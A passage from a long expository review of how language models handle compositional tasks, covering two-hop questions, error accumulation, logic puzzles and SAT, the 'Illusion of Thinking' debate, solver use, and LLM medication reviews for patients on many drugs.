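The models often stopped halfway, answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Twenty questions are too few for a precise estimate of the gap. Rewording them raised Qwen's score from 12 to 14 and cut its gap to 30%. Llama missed the first step in one case, and its gap depends on whether it still answered that combined question correctly.

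If a model reliably knows both facts, accumulation cannot explain these failures, because the independence baseline would be 100%. But if its answers vary between attempts, the model may fail a step it previously got right, so some of the measured gap would be ordinary accumulation.

### Knowing a fact in the wrong place

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied why a model can know two facts but fail to combine them. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch on invented facts, so they knew exactly what it had seen. The model learned every fact separately but practised two-step questions with only some of them. It learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in that practice, but accuracy stayed near chance if the second fact had only appeared alone, however long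 the training lasted.

Their explanation is that a transformer passes text through a series of layers in order, and in this model the lower layers looked up single facts. In the Hamlet question, the lower layers would find Denmark, and the upper layers would then have to find its capital. But for facts that had only appeared alone, the upper layers had only learned to output an answer that the lower layers had already found. When Zhang and colleagues ran the question through the same layers twice, the model could answer all types of new question.

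Larger models trained on ordinary text have similar trouble. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested two-step questions about birth years, which models had to answer without writing down the intermediate person. Most models performed close to random guessing. The largest, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, did slightly better, but most of its advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

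A model that writes "Hamlet's country is Denmark" before answering has an easier task because it has split a two-step question into two single-step ones. A gap measured on immediate answers is therefore weak evidence about a reasoning model that writes out its steps. The more relevant measure for such a model is how many steps it can write before making a mistake.

### Multiplication as a graph

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, studied tasks with many dependent steps. They represented each task as a computation graph, in which every intermediate value is a point and arrows connect it to the values it depends on. For 7 × 49, the graph contains these steps:

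1. 7 × 9 = 63, so write 3 and carry 6.
2. 7 × 4 = 28.
3. 28 + 6 = 34.
4. Join 34 and 3 to get 343.

The depth of the graph is the length of the longest chain of operations from an input to the answer. Here the chain runs from 63 to the carried 6, then to 34 and 343, so the depth is four. Width is the number of values the model must track in parallel. Step 2 adds to the width but not to the depth, because it does not depend on step 1.

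Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and that its accuracy fell to near zero on larger problems. Its accuracy fell similarly on larger versions of logic-grid puzzles and an optimisation problem. They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but did much worse on larger ones, even when it was trained on worked solutions.

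"Faith and Fate" concludes that the models were matching familiar pieces of computation graphs instead of applying a general procedure. One piece of evidence is that the partial computations behind correct answers appeared more often in the training data than those behind wrong answers. This is only a correlation, and common partial computations may also be easier.

When the models multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size absent from the training data, 82.3% of their correct final answers followed at least one wrong written step. The written procedure therefore cannot have produced most of these answers. Some parts of a product can also be found without a long procedure. For example, 7 × 49 must end in 3 because 7 × 9 does. But such shortcuts do not show that every correct answer came from matching, and Dziri and colleagues could not inspect the models' internal processing.

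### When errors compound

*Faith and Fate* also contains a mathematical argument that long computations almost always fail. Let *s*ₙ be the chance that the result is correct after *n* steps, ε the chance that a step turns a correct result into a wrong one, and *c* the chance that a step turns a wrong result back into a correct one. If ε and *c* are constant:

*s*ₙ = (1 − ε) × *s*ₙ₋₁ + *c* × (1 − *s*ₙ₋₁)

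As the number of steps grows, *s*ₙ approaches *c*/(*c* + ε). The table shows the effect of *c* when ε is 2%.

| Chance of recovery per step (*c*) | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.7% | 36.4% | 13.3% | 0% |
| 1% | 82.5% | 47.9% | 36.5% | 33.3% |
| 10% | 88.0% | 83.4% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

Dziri and colleagues assume that *c* is much smaller than ε, because a wrong intermediate value should lead to the right answer only by luck. That is reasonable for a model that writes each step once without revising it. A model that checks its work can correct its errors, and then its accuracy can level off far above zero. The argument also assumes that the error rate per step never falls to zero and does not depend on the number of steps.

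Even if these assumptions hold, the argument does not establish how long a computation has to be before it fails. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that small improvements in per-step accuracy greatly extend the range. If a model cannot recover from errors, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and about 693 at 99.9%.

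Their experiment shows that the error rate is not constant either. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. In every turn, the model looked up one word and added its number to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, and every turn had the same form. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error.

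One cause was the models' own earlier mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the conversation, the models became less accurate on later steps, even the larger ones. Reasoning models were not affected, and they also completed far longer computations in a single turn. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 432. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, completed more than 100. Newer versions have since replaced all of these models.

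Recovery depends on finding the error, which also gets harder as a task grows. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) asked models to find the first mistake in records of agents' work. Their accuracy was 11 to 22 percentage points lower on the longest quarter of the records. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5 solved 66% of problems and corrected 26.8% of its errors without outside help. The strongest model solved 94% but corrected only 16.7%. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder to self-correct. A model with a lower ε can therefore also have a lower *c*.

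### Two school problems in a row

*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that solve school mathematics problems can also solve them in pairs, where the answer to the first problem is a number in the second. The test, Compositional GSM, has 1,200 pairs. In one pair, the first problem is to find how many of 27 unicorns are female and live in the Scottish Highlands. A third live there, and two thirds of those are female, so the answer is six. In the second problem, Peter's locker holds that many cubic inches, Zack's is four times as large as Peter's, and Timothy's is twice as large as Zack's, so Timothy's holds 48 cubic inches.

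Hosseini and colleagues compare the score on pairs with the product of the scores on the separate problems:

reasoning gap = score on pairs − (score on first problems × score on second problems)

If a model solves 90% of each set separately, accumulation alone predicts 81% on the pairs. A score of 65% would give a gap of −16 percentage points.

Most of the models fell short of the prediction. Cheaper models fell short by 2 to 12 times as much as more expensive models from the same family, although their scores on separate problems were often similar. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored above 80% on a set of difficult competition problems but solved fewer than 60% of the pairs.

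There were two main causes. Some models made more mistakes on the first problem simply because the second was in the prompt, such as overlooking the word "each" or a phrase like "per month". Models also failed on the second problem after solving the first correctly. This second failure came from having to use the earlier answer rather than from the longer prompt, since models did nearly as well as usual when the first problem was present but the second did not depend on it.

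The models all date from 2024 or earlier, before most leading models reasoned at length, so the size of these gaps is a poor guide to current models. The comparison with separate problems is still a useful design.

### Novelty, length and simultaneous requirements

A combined task can be harder than its parts because the combination is unfamiliar, because the computation is longer, or because more requirements have to hold at once. Most tests change more than one of these.

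| Test | Unfamiliar combination | Longer computation | More simultaneous requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" held back | yes | no | no |
| SCAN, longer commands | yes | yes | no |
| Running totals (Sinha and colleagues) | no | yes | no |
| Compositional GSM | partly | yes | no |
| Lists of constraints (Vasileva) | increasingly | partly | yes |

The last row shows how a test can involve novelty without being designed to measure it. A request for exactly three paragraphs is common, but Vasileva's 36 constraint types allow about 24 million lists of twelve compatible constraints. A model has almost certainly not been trained on any particular one, so unfamiliar combinations could account for some of the load effect on long lists.

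*Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) tests web agents on new tasks built from familiar page components, such as forms and buttons. As the number of components rose from three to eight, Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 85% to 19% and GPT-4o mini's fell from 97% to 46%. If components failed independently at the constant rate implied by the three-component scores, the success rates with eight components would be 65% and 92%. The paper interprets the decline as a compositional generalisation gap. But the three-component tasks are also new combinations, so the decline is better evidence for an effect of the number of parts than for an effect of novelty.

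*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) holds novelty roughly constant. A model has to reconstruct a hidden rule that turns a string of zeros and ones into a single digit. The rule consists of many terms, each of which is active when certain digits are all 1, and the output depends on whether an odd number of terms is active. At each step, the model receives the correct earlier terms and new examples, and has to find the next term. Previous mistakes cannot accumulate because the earlier terms are always correct. The researchers generate the rules at random, so training data is very unlikely to contain them.

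Accuracy on the next term still collapsed as the number of earlier terms grew, sooner for small models than for leading ones. Koplow and colleagues call this number depth, but the earlier terms do not depend on one another. The model has to work out the effect of all of them on each example before it can find the next term. In the language of *Faith and Fate*, adding terms makes the graph wider more than deeper. The collapse therefore shows that more work per step can cause failure, even without a longer chain of dependent steps.

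A problem's structure affects reliability, as well as its size. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a number game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems with more numbers than it had trained on and produce forms of expression it had not seen. Among expressions of equal depth, it remained weakest on those nested to the right, such as 50 − (8 × (7 − 3)). This may be because a model writing from left to right has to write 50 before it has worked out the rest.

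### How far reasoning models have closed the gap

Reasoning models can handle most short chains and most long, repetitive ones. They can write down an intermediate result and use it later, which removes the main obstacle in the Hamlet question, and they can add numbers for hundreds or thousands of steps. They also seem able to handle some unfamiliar combinations. As evidence, Koplow and colleagues cite reported solutions to previously unsolved problems, such as the solution OpenAI claimed in 2026 to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. But such reports do not show how often models succeed on unfamiliar combinations.

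Tools close more of the gap. When models could write and run code in Koplow and colleagues' test, their performance did not collapse as the number of terms grew, even for small models. The model has to specify the calculation correctly only once, and the computer then repeats it for every example. This works when the rules are precise enough to program.

Training on combinations also helps, and it may be necessary. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of mathematics problems in which the second used the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the original problems alone. For a model with 14 billion parameters, accuracy was 80%, compared with 70%.

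*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped only if the model had already seen chains of two in supervised training. Otherwise the model did not improve at all, even though it could solve the problems separately. This resembles the SCAN result, where training on a few dozen combined "jump" commands made most of the others possible. An earlier study had found that reinforcement learning could teach models to combine skills they already had, so the need for these examples may depend on the task.

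None of this shows what happens when many requirements must be met at once. In a chain, a model can finish one step, write down the result and move on, but in the manager's notice about the water shut-off, a sentence with the right first letter can still push the text over the word limit. Any sentence may therefore need to change until the whole notice is finished.

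## Puzzles in which constraints share variables

Writing tasks mix the difficulty of each constraint with the difficulty of combining them. Logic puzzles, like the grids that Dziri and colleagues used, separate the two better because nearly all the difficulty comes from combining the clues. Each clue is easy to understand and check on its own, but the clues concern the same unknowns, so each one limits the values that the others allow.

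### A three-house puzzle

Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, give an example with three houses, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. Eric, Peter and Arnold live in one each. One drinks milk, one water and one tea, and their hobbies are photography, cooking and gardening. There are six clues:

1. Arnold is not in house 1.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer is not in house 1.
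4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker is not in house 2.

The names, drinks and hobbies can each be arranged in six ways, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible grids. Only one fits all the clues:

- By clue 4, someone lives to the left of the milk drinker, who therefore cannot be in house 1. Clue 6 rules out house 2, which leaves house 3.
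- Eric is therefore in house 3 (clue 2), and the cook is in house 2 (clue 4).
- Arnold is not in house 1 (clue 1) and Eric has house 3, so Arnold is in house 2 and drinks water (clue 5). Peter is in house 1 and drinks tea.
- The photographer is not in house 1 (clue 3) and the cook has house 2, so Eric is the photographer and Peter the gardener.

Computer scientists call this *propagation*. Each deduction removes options elsewhere, which makes the next deduction possible. Clue 6 alone excludes only one house for one person, but together with clue 4 it starts a chain of deductions that solves the whole grid.

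Some puzzles also need *backtracking*, which means making a guess, following its consequences and undoing it if they contradict a clue. Suppose clue 6 said instead that Peter is not the cook. A solver might guess that the milk drinker is in house 2. That would put Eric in house 2, the cook in house 1 and Arnold in house 3. Peter would then be in house 1 as the cook, which breaks the new clue, so the solver has to undo these steps and try house 3 for the milk drinker. A careful solver could avoid this guess by noticing that neither Eric nor Arnold can live in house 1, but such shortcuts are harder to find in larger puzzles.

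### Satisfiability and the ratio of clauses to variables

Satisfiability (SAT) problems are the simplest form of this kind of puzzle. Each variable is either true or false, and each constraint is a *clause*, a list of conditions of which at least one must hold. In 3-SAT, each clause has three conditions. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) presents such problems as choices from a menu. For example, Jay likes nachos and ratatouille and dislikes pie, so an order satisfies Jay if it includes nachos, includes ratatouille or leaves out pie. The task is to find an order that satisfies every guest, or to report that none exists.

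With *n* dishes there are 2ⁿ possible orders. Each guest rules out one in eight of them, so with *m* guests:

average number of orders that satisfy everyone = 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ

With ten dishes there are 1,024 possible orders. On average, about 71 of them satisfy a random group of 20 guests, and about three satisfy a group of 43. A group of 80 almost never has an order that satisfies everyone.

The chance that a large random 3-SAT problem has a solution depends on the ratio of clauses to variables, *m*/*n*, and drops sharply from nearly 100% to nearly zero at a ratio of about 4.27. Between that ratio and about 5.19, most problems have no solution, but the average number of solutions is still above one because a few problems have very many.

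Problems near the threshold are also the hardest for standard solving programs. Well below it, there are many solutions, so a program soon finds one. Well above it, guesses quickly lead to contradictions, so the program can rule out whole groups of assignments early. Near the threshold, solutions are rare or absent, and a bad guess may not lead to a contradiction for a long time. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, ran the solver MiniSat on random problems with 75 variables. The median number of guesses rose to a peak near the threshold and then fell as they added more clauses.

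More constraints therefore do not always make a puzzle harder. In the three-house puzzle, for example, a seventh clue placing Eric in house 3 would make it easier. A constraint count means little unless researchers also report the ratio of constraints to unknowns, the number of possible answers and the number of dependent steps needed to reach the right answer.

### Language models across the transition

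Hazra and colleagues tested five models on about 5,000 random problems with up to ten variables. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well far from the threshold, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near it. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did better near the threshold than the others did on easy problems. In its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 guessed, ran into contradictions and backtracked, but it sometimes stopped before trying every possibility or lost track of a clause.

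The other models may have produced their solver-like curve without searching, by using two shortcuts that fail near the threshold. When a problem has many solutions, a careless guess often works, and these models did better on problems with more solutions. When a problem has very many clauses, "no solution" is nearly always right, and a model can guess that from the length of the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues tested 12 models on problems with 75 variables and found a different curve. Most models answered "satisfiable" almost regardless of the ratio, so they were nearly always right at a ratio of 3.5 and nearly always wrong at 5 and above, where the problems were getting easier for MiniSat. Only GPT-5's answers roughly followed the true pattern, though they changed much more gradually.

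To avoid rewarding models that always give the same answer, Zhang and colleagues paired each unsatisfiable problem with a satisfiable one that differed by a single small edit, and gave credit only when a model judged both correctly. Such a model scores zero, and flipping a coin scores 25% on average. GPT-5 scored 79% with 25 variables, while models without reasoning typically scored below 20%. With 50 variables GPT-5 scored 35%, but only about a fifth of its runs finished within the time limit, so this figure is weak evidence of what it could do with more time.

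Problems that are harder for a solver are not always harder for a model. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) compared two families of formulas with nearly the same ratio and the same maximum clause length. For one family, the standard method of proof needs exponentially many steps as the formulas grow, while the other has short proofs. Overall, models' accuracy on the two families differed by only 1.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The family with the higher accuracy also varied between models. Therefore, neither the ratio nor the amount of work a solver does can replace a direct measurement of a model's accuracy.

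### ZebraLogic

ZebraLogic, published in February 2025, has 1,000 puzzles like the three-house example, with two to six houses and two to six attributes. To make each puzzle, software starts from a finished grid, lists the clues that are true of it, and removes them one by one as long as the solution remains unique. A puzzle with *N* houses and *M* attributes has (*N*!)ᴹ possible grids, from four for the smallest size to about 10¹⁷ for the largest. A model solves a puzzle only if it fills the entire grid correctly.

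| Model | Under 10³ grids | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

Lin and colleagues call this decline the "curse of complexity". Larger models did better on small puzzles but hardly any better on large ones. Reasoning at length helped far more than model size. o1-preview, an early version of o1, wrote about ten times as many tokens as GPT-4o. It wrote more on puzzles where a solver had to backtrack more often, but this increase levelled off at about 30 backtracks, even though the hardest puzzles required more.

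GPT-4o, one of the models without reasoning, could produce the right grid for many puzzles but often failed to pick it out, although a short program can check a finished grid against the clues. When GPT-4o tried each puzzle 128 times, at least one answer was right for 69.1% of puzzles, compared with 31.7% for a single attempt. Choosing its most common answer solved only 37.6%, and asking it to check and correct its own answer solved 33.0%.

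Adding irrelevant clues can also make a puzzle harder. *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) added five such clues to puzzles with four houses and five attributes, and the accuracy of o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, fell by about 15 percentage points. The number of possible grids and the solution stayed the same, so this is a load effect. The drop is only about a third of the 46-point gap between o3-mini's 42% on these puzzles and its 88% on ZebraLogic's puzzles of similar size, although *MultiZebraLogic* attributes the whole gap to irrelevant clues.

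ZebraLogic's original results are now well out of date. In June 2026, the best score on its public leaderboard was 91.7%, by o3-mini with high reasoning effort. That model dates from January 2025, so current models would probably score higher. The curse of complexity affected the models that Lin and colleagues tested, but the puzzle size at which it sets in is not fixed.

### The Illusion of Thinking

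In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported a more dramatic failure. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that they could enlarge step by step. Two of the puzzles became the centre of a dispute:

- In *Tower of Hanoi*, the model moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. It may move only one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
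- In *River Crossing*, several actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

Models attempted each puzzle size 25 times, and a program checked every move. A single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. On the smallest puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium sizes, but beyond a certain size every model scored close to zero. Scores fell to that level at around eight disks in Tower of Hanoi, which need 255 moves, and at only three pairs in River Crossing, which need 11 crossings.

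Two further findings suggest that length alone did not explain the collapse. Models began to write less reasoning as puzzles approached the point of collapse, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, another of the four puzzles, also did not help.

In Tower of Hanoi, though, the accumulation of errors over more moves would by itself make the solve rate fall very steeply, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which would imply about 99.3% accuracy per move if its errors were independent. The table shows the solve rates that the same per-move accuracy would produce with other numbers of disks.

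| Disks | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 31 | 63 | 127 | 255 | 511 | 1,023 |
| Chance of no error | 81% | 66% | 43% | 18% | 3% | 0.1% |

A model with a small, constant error rate would therefore seem to collapse between seven and nine disks. The real error rate was not constant, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before the 50th with twelve. Still, the collapse in the overall score is poor evidence that the model suddenly lost ability.

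### Output limits and unsolvable instances

Lawsen (2025) argued that the experiments' design had caused the failures, in a comment written largely by Claude Opus and titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. One objection was that long solutions might not fit within the models' output limits, and that models sometimes cut a solution short to avoid a very long answer. The first version of the comment overestimated how many tokens were needed. In the corrected version, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, so the limit cannot directly explain a collapse at eight. Lawsen's remaining argument is that models stop early by choice.

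Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that the first wrong move usually came long before the end. With eight disks, it came around move 40 or 50 of 255. A model that had merely stopped early would have made no wrong move. They also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a budget of 30,000 tokens. No answer was cut off, and the paper concludes that token limits were not the main cause of failure.

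Lawsen's second objection was clearly right. Shojaee and colleagues had included River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and had counted every answer to them as a failure. The revised paper omits these puzzles and notes that the models had already failed with three pairs, where a solution exists.

### Which collapses survived retesting

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions of River Crossing. Gemini had little trouble when the boat held two people, the size Shojaee and colleagues had used for three pairs. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but it struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

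The 100-pair puzzle is easy because it has a simple repeating solution. One pair stays with the boat and takes the other pairs across one at a time, so nobody is separated from their agent. This needs 197 crossings but no search. With a boat that holds only three people, that method is impossible and few sequences work. The number of people is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and the reported collapse in River Crossing came partly from impossible puzzles and partly from the particular models tested.

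The evidence for a collapse on the Tower of Hanoi is stronger. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, so answer length was not a problem, but Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress. The exact point of failure is uncertain because there were only ten attempts at each size. Errors also accumulate just as they would if all the moves were requested at once, because one wrong move in any batch still spoils the solution.

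*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) addressed the accumulation of errors. It split Tower of Hanoi into single moves, sampled several answers for each, and discarded those with signs of trouble. It accepted a move only when that move led every alternative by a set number of votes. This lowered the error rate per move enough to solve the 20-disk puzzle, which takes just over a million moves, without a mistake. The models' limit at eight disks therefore came from writing a long solution without checks, not from an inability to choose the right move.

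Newer models still have such limits. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro on nine families of puzzles and again reported a sharp collapse on long versions of Tower of Hanoi. The finding that models reason less as puzzles get harder does not always hold. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro succeeded at stacking blocks into a required order, a task similar to one of Apple's four puzzles, and its reasoning grew in proportion to the plan's complexity.

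### Harder puzzles in 2026

Researchers have since built puzzles hard enough that stronger models can still fail. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested 51 models on 300 pen-and-paper logic puzzles of 20 kinds. Each puzzle has a single solution, and a program can check any partly filled board and identify any rule it breaks. Models answered either in one attempt or over many turns, checking the board as they went.

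| Model | One attempt | With repeated checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning effort | 20.2% | 56.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.3% | 30.0% |

These checks report a broken rule before the model builds further deductions on the mistake. They do not show which move to make, and even with them GPT-5.2 failed to solve 44% of the puzzles. A typical attempt with the checks lasted 29 turns and 17 minutes, and the longest took more than 14 hours. Both models now have successors.

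*TopoBench* (2026) tests models on puzzles whose rules concern the layout of the whole board. The hard puzzles have the same types of rule as the easy ones and only slightly larger boards, but they require a much longer chain of dependent deductions, so a count of rule types would miss the main difference between the levels. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 did far better than other models on the easy puzzles, but they too failed to solve most of the hard ones.

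### Solving in text and calling a solver

A model that solves a puzzle in text has to do the search itself and keep track of every deduction and guess. It can instead translate the clues into a formal language and leave the search to a solver, a program that tries combinations systematically. The model can then translate each clue without working out what the others imply, because the solver handles the interactions between them. The main remaining risk is accumulation, because the more clues there are, the more likely the model is to mistranslate at least one.

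When Hazra and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo translate their menu problems into input for the solver MiniSat, accuracy rose to nearly 100% at every ratio of clauses to variables, including near the threshold. But the menus followed a fixed template, so an ordinary program could have translated them too.

*From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to ZebraLogic. The model turns each clue into a call to a tool, and a solver looks for grids that fit. If the solver finds no solution, at least one translation must be too strict, and if it finds several, at least one is too loose. The model receives this feedback and tries again. With Devstral Small 2, an open model with 24 billion parameters, the system solved 97.9% of the puzzles and did almost as well on the largest (96.5%) as on the smallest (97.5%). If translation errors were independent,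 this would mean about 99.8% accuracy per clue.

They also built 400 larger puzzles, with up to eight houses, ten attributes and about 10⁴⁶ possible grids. gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, solved 84.75% of them with this system and 40.5% with Logic-LM, an older system that also uses a solver. Success therefore depends heavily on the form in which a model has to express the clues.

Without a solver, gpt-oss-20b solved none of the new, larger puzzles, but on every attempt it reached the limit of about 30,000 tokens before giving an answer. The limit on the original ZebraLogic puzzles was 4,096 tokens, less than o1 used on average. This limit held back reasoning models even when they had a solver. With the solver, gpt-oss-20b solved 33.5% of the largest original puzzles under the 4,096-token limit, but 94% of the easier group of new puzzles under the limit of about 30,000, although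 the new puzzles are bigger. Comparing results with and without a solver therefore exaggerates how badly these models reason in text.

Lawsen tested Tower of Hanoi by asking models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. That solution has 32,767 moves, too many to write out within a limit of 64,000 tokens. Models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 usually succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that they can write down a famous procedure, which is easier than solving an unfamiliar puzzle and different from carrying out thousands of moves without a mistake.

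Shojaee and colleagues object that using tools shows nothing about a model's own reasoning, and compare it to answering a calculus exam with software. That is a good reason to exclude tools from a study of reasoning. But someone who needs a correct staff rota cares only whether the answer is right, so the test with the solver is the relevant one for them.

A solver guarantees only that its answer fits the translated clues. If a model dropped the "not" from clue 1 of the three-house puzzle, exactly one grid would still fit, but Arnold and Peter would be swapped. The feedback used by Skaisgiris and colleagues could not detect this error, because their system accepts any translation that produces a unique grid.

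## Reviewing the medicines of patients who take many

Polypharmacy, the regular use of several medicines by one patient, usually five or more, is a natural test of how models handle interacting rules that often depend on judgement. These rules differ from the clues in a logic puzzle, which can be stated exactly for a solver. A medicine can interact with another medicine, with a disease or with poor kidney function, and it can stop fitting the goals of treatment. For example, a statin that lowers the risk of a heart attack over many years may offer little to someone receiving palliative care.

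Polypharmacy affects 52% of inpatients worldwide, according to an estimate cited by Riyazat, Lelo and colleagues (2026) in *MARD*. *Evaluating accuracy and reproducibility of large language model performance on critical care* puts the average for critically ill patients at 13 to 20 medicines at a time.

### Pairs and larger combinations

A patient who takes *m* medicines has *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs that might interact. The number of possible groups of three grows even faster.

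| Medicines | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 15 | 105 | 455 |

Each medicine also has to suit each of the patient's diseases. With ten medicines and four diseases, that adds 40 combinations to the 45 pairs of medicines.

Most of these combinations are harmless. Riyazat and colleagues took about 1.46 million known interactions from DrugBank, a reference database with 19,853 drugs. Those interactions make up under 1% of the possible pairs, although the share is probably higher among medicines in common use. Hospital software can easily look up every pair on a patient's list, but picking out the few interactions that matter for that patient is harder. Riyazat and colleagues cite a review of 16 studies in which prescribers overrode 90% of interaction alerts.

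Looking up pairs can also give the wrong answer when a risk depends on three or more facts. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) describes two such cases from a test of gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025.

- A 68-year-old man took the blood thinner apixaban and had a raised level of creatinine, a sign of weak kidneys. The model recommended a lower dose. Guidelines call for one only if the patient is also over 80 or weighs less than 60 kg. A check that considers only apixaban and creatinine has to warn about every such patient or about none, and either policy is wrong for some of them.
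- An 82-year-old woman with chronic kidney disease took a diuretic and a blood pressure medicine, and rubbed an anti-inflammatory gel on sore muscles. The model warned of sudden kidney damage and recommended stopping the gel immediately. But too little of the gel enters the blood to cause such effects. The warning depended on three medicines and a disease, and the fact that one medicine was a gel cancelled it.

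Applying even expert rules about risky combinations takes this kind of judgement. In the same study, 73 patients matched a standard prescribing warning, such as a beta-blocker for someone with asthma. The clinician who reviewed them agreed that 51 needed a change for that reason. In 20 of the other 22, the clinician found a different problem.

### Predicting a single interaction

Current models are unreliable even on a single pair of drugs if they have to explain how the two interact. Riyazat and colleagues built MARD, a small language model trained for this task. Given the antifungal voriconazole and the cancer drug axitinib, it should answer that voriconazole slows the breakdown of axitinib and so raises the amount of axitinib in the body.

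The researchers sorted interactions into seven families and scored models by macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives every family equal weight. On about 500 new combinations of drugs, MARD scored 0.54, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.56 and GPT-4o scored 0.47. An older type of neural network scored 0.88 on a random split of the data but only 0.40 on new combinations, much like the networks that failed on "jump twice". A version of MARD that had only learned to imitate other models' answers contradicted itself in 51% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two drugs. Further training and checks reduced this to about 10%.

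Every pair in this test is a known interaction, so the scores do not show how often a model would flag a harmless pair. The system also takes only two drugs at a time. To review three drugs, a user would have to run it on each of the three pairs, and could still miss an effect that occurs only when all three are taken together.

### A patient with low blood pressure

One of the cases from Normand and colleagues shows how a review can go wrong even when the model finds the right problem. The patient has atrial fibrillation (an irregular and often fast heartbeat), heart failure and low blood pressure. The patient's medicines include nebivolol, amlodipine, furosemide and spironolactone, all of which lower blood pressure. A reviewer could reason as follows:

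1. The patient's blood pressure is too low, so at least one of these medicines should probably go.
2. Furosemide and spironolactone also treat heart failure, so stopping either could make that condition worse.
3. Nebivolol is a beta-blocker, which slows the heart. Stopping it could set off a dangerously fast rhythm and put the patient in hospital.
4. Amlodipine has no such second role here, so it is the safest one to stop.

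The model correctly identified that the patient needed less blood pressure treatment, but it recommended stopping nebivolol, whereas the clinician would have stopped amlodipine. The model did not mention that nebivolol also controlled the patient's heartbeat, and it expressed no uncertainty.

The best choice here depends on what the patient would lose by stopping each medicine, which in turn depends on the patient's diseases and other medicines together. A list of forbidden pairs would therefore not have solved the case. It resembles the manager's notice about the water shut-off, where a sentence could meet one constraint and break another.

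### The NHS study

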